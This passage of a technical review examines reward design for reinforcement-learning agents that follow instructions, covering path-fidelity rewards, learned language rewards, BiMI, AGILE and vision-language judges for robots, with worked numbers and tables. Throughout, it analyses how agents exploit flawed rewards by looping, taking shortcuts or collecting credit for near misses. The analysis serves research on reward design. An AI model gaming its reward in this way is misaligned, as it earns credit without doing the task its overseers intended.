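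The addition does not close the loophole in the fixed reward. Without discounting, the nDTW terms for a successful agent add up to three times its final nDTW, minus the value at the start. An agent can therefore lose at most 3 points by straying from the route, while every loop adds 1, so four loops would more than make up for failing completely to match the route. Rewarding the change in distance would remove the incentive to loop.

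A fidelity reward also requires a reference route for every training instruction, and it suits only instructions that specify the route. If the instruction is just "go to the kitchen", a reward based on nDTW penalises an agent for taking an equally good route through a different door.

### A navigation agent of 2026

In *GN0*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both imitation and a fidelity reward to train a navigation agent built on a pretrained vision-language model. They first trained it to imitate routes from a path planner. They then let it move by itself while the planner supplied the correct action for each situation it reached, a method called DAgger. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with a reward for matching a reference sequence of actions. The agent proposed eight sequences for each situation, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average.

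The reward compares the positions and headings that a proposed action sequence would produce with those of the reference, and adds a bonus if the first action is right. It subtracts penalties for collisions, sequences of the wrong length and output in an invalid format. The agent can therefore earn reward without reaching the destination.

This rewards following the described route only if the reference follows it too. In the DAgger stage, the planner computed the shortest collision-free path from the agent's current position to the destination, even for tasks with a route description. Li and colleagues collected the references for reinforcement learning by a similar procedure. If those also came from the planner, an agent that had left the described route would earn the most by taking the shortest path to the destination rather than returning to the route.

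Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of the version that uses only first-person images from 41.9% to 46.9% in familiar scenes and from 28.1% to 38.9% in unfamiliar ones. On a version of R2R with continuous movement, the agent succeeded on 67.7% of routes. The evaluation also reports final distance to the destination, whether the agent ever came near it, path length and SPL. An agent that reached the right place by a shortcut the instructions didn't describe could score well on all these measures.

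## Learned rewards that accept near misses

A program can check whether an agent has touched a chair, or how closely its path matches a recorded route. But no program can check every instruction that people might give in their own words, such as "jump over the skull while going to the left". For such instructions, developers often train a neural network to estimate whether the agent's behaviour matches the instruction, and use the network's output as a reward. A reward for behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction is called a *false positive reward*. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, so false positives that are rare at first can end up supplying most of the agent's reward.

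Some of these networks are classifiers, which receive the instruction and a record of the behaviour and estimate the probability that they match. Others convert the instruction and the behaviour into *embeddings*, lists of numbers meant to capture their meaning. The reward is then the *cosine similarity* of the two lists, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v)/(|u| |v|)

This is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Developers usually add the learned reward to a rare reward for completing the whole task, a method called *language reward shaping*.

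### Rewarding the right mix of actions

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, developed an early reward of this kind for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and rarely scores. They paid online workers to write instructions for three-second clips of human play. They then trained a classifier called LEARN to predict whether an instruction matched a clip, based only on how often each action occurred in the clip. During reinforcement learning, the agent received potential-based shaping rewards, where the potential was the probability of a match minus the probability of a mismatch.

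The agent also got +1 for reaching a goal position. Across 15 tasks, agents with the language reward averaged 1,529 successful episodes in 500,000 steps, compared with 903 for agents without it. The language reward made learning significantly faster on 11 tasks and significantly slower on one.

LEARN can't detect which objects are involved or the order of the actions. If the instruction is to jump over the skull while going left, an agent that jumps and runs left in an empty corner can score as high as one that clears the skull. Goyal and colleagues suggest that action counts still helped because most objects in the game can be used in only one way.

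### Paying for part of the instruction

LEARN's agents had no special help with exploration. In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) tested whether language rewards still help an agent that explores well. They trained agents in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge with PPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and usually added a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The instructions came from game forums. Those for one room were to climb down a ladder, cross a conveyor belt, jump to a rope, avoid a skull, take a key and return to a door near the start.

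To control the errors in the reward, Huang and colleagues simulated a reward model by comparing the agent's actions and positions with stored examples of each instruction being carried out. Under the strictest rule, an agent earned 1 for completing an instruction in the right order. A looser rule also gave 0.5 for a partial match, such as the right movement in the wrong place. The loosest rule gave partial credit and ignored the order of the instructions. They also trained a real classifier on about 5,000 annotated clips.

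The table shows how quickly agents with the curiosity bonus learned to complete each room. The score is higher when wins come earlier in training, and the percentages are the share of runs that succeeded.

| Language reward | Room A1 | Room A2 | Room B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 (100%) | 0.63 (100%) | 0.82 (100%) |
| full matches only | 0.43 (100%) | 0.57 (100%) | 0.82 (100%) |
| partial matches too | 0.23 (50%) | 0.17 (70%) | 0.16 (100%) |
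| partial matches, any order | 0.15 (50%) | all failed | all failed |
| trained classifier | 0.17 (40%) | all failed | 0.03 (10%) |

Rewarding partial matches hurt performance most in A2 and B3. Every run in B3 eventually succeeded, but learning was much slower than with no language reward. In A1, the easiest room, half the runs failed. If those runs scored zero, the successful ones averaged about 0.45, roughly the same as with rewards for full matches only. Partial credit in that room apparently either stopped an agent from learning or did it little harm.

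When the order of the instructions didn't matter, agents in A2 kept walking left towards the door, as the last instruction says, but they couldn't open it without the key. The door was close to the start, so they found this reward long before they found the key.

Less detailed instructions had a milder effect. Leaving out intermediate steps didn't slow learning significantly, but leaving out a whole kind of information, such as which actions to use, made learning slower and less predictable.

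Without the curiosity bonus, PPO failed in all three rooms. Adding the reward for full matches let it succeed in every run in A2, with a score of 0.29. An accurate language reward can therefore help an agent that explores poorly, which may explain the gains from LEARN. Huang and colleagues argue that earlier studies made language rewards look better by comparing them with weak alternatives.

These scores measure how soon an agent completes the room, not whether it follows the instructions. In A2, the agent with only the curiosity bonus jumped off a cliff instead of taking the ladder, which may be why it learned faster than the agent rewarded for full matches. A user who cared about the route would prefer the slower agent.

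### Slower learning or a different best policy

The 2023 study also gives a mathematical argument for why near misses slow learning. Let G_full be the average return of policies that reach the goal, G_near the return of policies that only partly match the instruction, and P the probability that the current policy is one that reaches the goal. Huang and colleagues write the direction in which an actor-critic update changes the policy as

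k · G_near · ∇π(a | s) + (G_full − G_near) · P · ∇π(a | s)

Here k is treated as a constant, and ∇π(a | s) is the change in the network's weights that makes action a more probable. They interpret the second term as the pull towards the goal and the first as a deviation from it. If G_full is 1, raising G_near from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the factor G_full − G_near from 0.9 to 0.5.

The argument assumes that partly matching policies never reach the goal, that all other unsuccessful policies earn nothing, and that training starts from a policy drawn uniformly at random. A more serious problem is that it uses the same estimated return for every action. The algorithm needs higher estimates for better actions, and without those differences its updates cancel out on average. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, includes a nearly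 identical derivation in an appendix but marks it as deprecated because a reviewer found it problematic.

Suppose that early in training an agent completes an instruction in 1 episode out of 1,000 and partly matches it in 100 others. If completing it earns 1 point and a partial match earns 0.5, partial matches supply 50 of the 51 points the agent collects. Training will then mostly reinforce partial matches, even though completing the instruction earns twice as much. As partial matches become more frequent, the agent may try the full instruction even less often.

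The 2023 study also claims that language reward shaping can be potential-based, with a potential that rises with each instruction the agent carries out. According to the theorem on potential-based shaping, such a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. The theorem does not cover how long an agent takes to find a best policy, or whether it finds one before training stops, so it is compatible with the damage in the experiments.

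The guarantee is also weaker in practice than the study suggests. The proof assumes that episodes never end, but real episodes do, and neither this potential nor LEARN's has to be zero when they end.

In the simulated rooms, though, leftover potential probably didn't make near misses the best policy, because Huang and colleagues set the rewards so that a partial match always earned less in total than a full match. The best explanation for the failures there is therefore slow learning, or agents getting stuck during the 20 million frames of training.

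A trained reward model can also change the best policy. Two models in the 2024 study could give up to 2 points per instruction in an episode, before scaling, and moved on to the next instruction after reaching that limit. Suppose doing the wrong thing scores 0.4 at every step, and this is enough to earn reward. After five steps, the agent has collected all the language reward for that instruction without carrying it out. Only the game's own reward, which comes at the end, still favours real completion, and discounting can make that reward too small to matter.

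### Opposite outcomes with similar scores

Huang and colleagues identify two ways in which cosine similarity produces false positives. One is that opposite outcomes can have similar embeddings. For example, "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words but lead to very different results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the instruction to take the red pill has the embedding (3, 1, 0), where the 3 represents taking a pill and the other two numbers represent red and blue. If a video of the agent taking the blue pill has the embedding (3, 0, 1), the similarity is 9/10, so the agent gets 90% of the maximum score for taking the wrong pill.

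Similarity scores also often fail to reflect missing or misordered steps. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may earn reward just for picking up the tool. If the instruction is to turn off machinery before maintaining it, doing the maintenance first may score nearly as high as following the correct order.

The researchers tested for both problems by altering matched pairs of instructions and recorded behaviour. They played videos backwards, put "do not" before instructions, swapped the order of two combined tasks, and cut one task out of either the video or the text. The altered pairs no longer matched, but the reward models still gave them high scores, even though the models had been trained on similar pairs as examples of mismatches.

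While training on Montezuma's Revenge, agents tended to repeat the easiest movement that earned reward, such as walking in one direction, instead of trying actions that needed careful timing. The reward models even rewarded them for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, a grid world where the agent had to visit several objects in order, the models also failed to reward many genuine completions, probably because its abstract shapes look nothing like the images used in pretraining.

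Accuracy on a test set did not guarantee a useful reward. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, about 98% of the reward models' approvals on test data were correct, yet agents trained with them did badly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to situations unlike those in the training data. The rarity of success early in training could also contribute.

Suppose a reward model approves 95% of genuine completions and 2% of everything else. On a test set where half the examples are genuine, 98% of its approvals are correct. If an untrained agent completes the instruction in only one clip out of 1,000, about 5% of the approvals are correct, even though the model's error rates haven't changed. Reinforcement learning can make this worse by steering the agent towards cases the model wrongly approves.

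### Missed completions and false rewards

The 2024 study argues that false positives do more harm than false negatives, which are genuine completions that go unrewarded. To compare them, the researchers took a reward model that correctly identified every subgoal and damaged it in two ways. One version gave no reward at x% of the rewarding locations. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a single reward of 0.1 at locations covering x% of the map. Agents trained with the false positives scored lower.

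However, the same percentage of false positives and false negatives can change the total reward by very different amounts. Suppose a map has 1,000 locations and ten subgoals worth 1 point each. With x at 20, the false negatives remove two subgoals, or 2 points. The false positives add 200 rewards of 0.1 points each, or 20 points in total, which is twice what all the subgoals are worth. So the experiment shows that many small false rewards can be harmful, but not that one false positive does more harm than one false negative.

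In the three rooms, a reward model that missed every completion would leave the agent with only its curiosity bonus, which gave an average score of 0.55. Rewarding partial matches lowered the average to 0.18. Missing completions would do less harm here only because curiosity gave the agent another way to find the goal. Plain PPO, with no curiosity bonus or language reward, never found it.

Huang and colleagues also argue theoretically from an upper limit on how much a misleading estimate of progress can hurt the agent. The limit stays controlled if the estimate is too low. If it is too high, the agent may be drawn towards states where the estimate is even higher, and the limit can become much looser. This is a reason to be cautious about overestimates, but a looser limit doesn't prove that learning will be slower.

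A reward model that misses too many completions can also slow the agent's search. The same study models an untrained agent's search as a random walk, in which the time to cover a distance grows with the square of that distance. Splitting a distance D into n equal parts, each with its own reward, reduces the search time from D² to n(D/n)², or D²/n. The agent loses this advantage if the reward model misses the intermediate completions.

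### A stricter, less frequent reward

Huang and colleagues designed BiMI (Binary Mutual Information) to reduce false positives. It gives a reward only when a similarity score exceeds a threshold q̂. It gives that reward once, then moves on to the next instruction. The researchers calibrate the threshold on genuine examples, aiming to accept at least 90% of them. This controls how many genuine completions the model misses, but the number of near misses it accepts still depends on how well the scores separate them from genuine completions.

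The second part of BiMI reduces the reward for an instruction that the model seems to recognise all the time:

reward = max(1[score ≥ q̂] − f, 0)

The bracket is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The number f is the share of steps in the previous training round on which the model judged the instruction fulfilled. For "climb the ladder", a share of 2% gives a reward of 0.98, and a share of 60% gives 0.4.

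The table compares agents with and without BiMI. Pixl2R evaluates a single image, while ELLM- uses changes over several images. The curiosity bonus, DEIR, rewards new observations. Scores reflect how reliably the agents completed each environment's subtasks and are comparable only within a column.

| Reward added to the task reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
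| curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R and curiosity | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM- and curiosity | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- with BiMI, and curiosity | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Huang and colleagues report that BiMI improved scores by an average of 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for ELLM-. Most of the improvement came from Minigrid, and the baselines were reward models that had made agents perform worse than they did with no language reward. Compared with curiosity alone, BiMI with curiosity brought a clear gain only in Montezuma's Revenge. In Minigrid, the combination scored 57.7 or 56.2, against 55.5 for curiosity alone, which is too close to count as an improvement.

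In Crafter, every agent with a language reward did worse than one with no added reward. The fixed list of instructions didn't cover emergencies such as zombie attacks. BiMI's reduction of the reward for frequently detected instructions also hurt there, because a player has to repeat some actions, such as drinking water, to survive. The reduction applies whether the model wrongly detects an instruction everywhere or the agent actually carries it out often.

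### Retraining the reward model on the agent's attempts

The reward models in the 2023 and 2024 studies stayed fixed while the agents learned, so an agent could keep exploiting the same mistake. *Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples* (AGILE), the method Bahdanau and colleagues developed for their grid world of coloured blocks, keeps retraining the reward model while the agent learns, using the agent's own attempts as negative examples. The negative examples for LEARN and for CounterAlign, the robot-training method of Kondoh and colleagues, included recorded actions paired with the wrong instructions.

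Training starts with instructions paired with pictures of correct final arrangements. The agent receives an instruction c and tries to carry it out. At each step, the reward model estimates the probability D(c, s) that the current state s fulfils the instruction, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if this probability is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The system stores the states the agent passes through. The reward model then trains on the correct arrangements as positive examples and the stored states as negative ones, while the agent trains on the new rewards. If the agent finds an arrangement that wrongly earns reward, it produces similar arrangements more often, and these can become negative examples.

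This causes a problem once the agent succeeds, because its correct arrangements also go into the store as negative examples. Suppose an agent finishes an arrangement on step 10 of a 30-step episode and leaves it alone. About two thirds of the stored states are correct, and training on them would teach the reward model to reject arrangements that satisfy the instruction. The rewards would become less accurate, and the agent would perform worse.

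Bahdanau and colleagues therefore rank the stored states by the reward model's score and discard the highest-scoring ones, which are the most likely to be correct. Their best setting kept only the lowest-scoring 25% as negative examples. In the invented episode, this would remove all the correct states if the model ranked them highest. Keeping more of the stored states made learning faster at first, but performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps.

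At the 25% setting, the agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes on the task with 990 possible instructions about where to put things. It learned faster than an ordinary agent trained on the true reward and did nearly as well as one that also practised predicting rewards. It did equally well on instructions left out of training. But it needed more than 100,000 example arrangements for its best results, and its success rate was only 60% with 8,000.

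The discard rule can also keep the reward model from learning to reject near misses. If half the stored states are near misses that score higher than the rest, the rule discards them all. If 90% are near misses, at least 15 of every 25 negative examples are too, and the reward model starts learning to reject them. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that keeping too few of the stored states can deprive the model of its most informative negative examples. This did little harm in their grid world, since the reward model's judgements reached 99.5% accuracy.

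Early in training, AGILE's reward model had a false positive rate of 20% to 50%, depending on the setting. The researchers think these mistakes may have helped by giving the agent easier goals at first. AGILE's false rewards became rarer as the reward model improved, while the simulated rules in Montezuma's Revenge kept rewarding the same partial matches, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

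AGILE was less reliable at arranging blocks into shapes, a task for which nobody had written a reward program. People judged 58% of the final arrangements correct. The success rate was 92% with four blocks and 24% with eight, when blocks of another colour could get in the way. The reward model remained useful when the environment changed. After the researchers made red squares impossible to move, success on instructions mentioning them fell from 98% to 52%. Training the agent further with the old reward model, now kept fixed, raised success to 69.3%.

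### Asking a model whether a robot succeeded

A developer can now ask a pretrained vision-language model directly whether a video shows a robot completing its task. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, used a version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters to judge attempts by the robot policy π0.5. The original model wasn't accurate enough, so they trained it further on real attempts labelled as successes or failures. It counts an attempt as a success if

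P("yes" | video, instruction) > α

Raising the threshold α makes the judgement stricter. Guo and colleagues report that the threshold greatly reduces false positives.

Most of the videos the reward model judges come from a *world model*, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each movement. It generates 500 imagined attempts for each kind of task. The robot then learns to imitate its real successes and the imagined attempts judged successful, including any failures misjudged as successes.

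The table shows, with invented numbers, why a strict threshold can be worthwhile. The example has 1,000 attempts, a lenient threshold that accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures, and a strict threshold that accepts 50% of successes and 1% of failures.

| Real success rate | Threshold | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Failures among demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | lenient | 360 | 60 | 14% |
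| 40% | strict | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| 10% | lenient | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10% | strict | 50 | 9 | 15% |

False positives matter most on the tasks the robot is worst at, because it fails so often there. The strict threshold rejects half the good demonstrations, but the world model can easily generate more. An agent that has to explore a real room can't replace missed rewards as easily.

The world model can also introduce false positives by showing a success where the real movement would have failed. The reward model can't catch these because the video does show the task being completed. When Guo and colleagues replayed 20 failed interactions in a world model trained further only on expert attempts, it showed 11 of them as successes. After further training on the robot's own attempts, including failures, it did so for one.

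The whole method raised the robot's success rate by 39.2 percentage points, 11.6 of which came from the imagined attempts. Only some of the tasks clearly test whether the robot follows instructions. To stack the right blocks, it has to use the instruction to pick two of four colours, but it could wipe a whiteboard or open a book without using the instruction.
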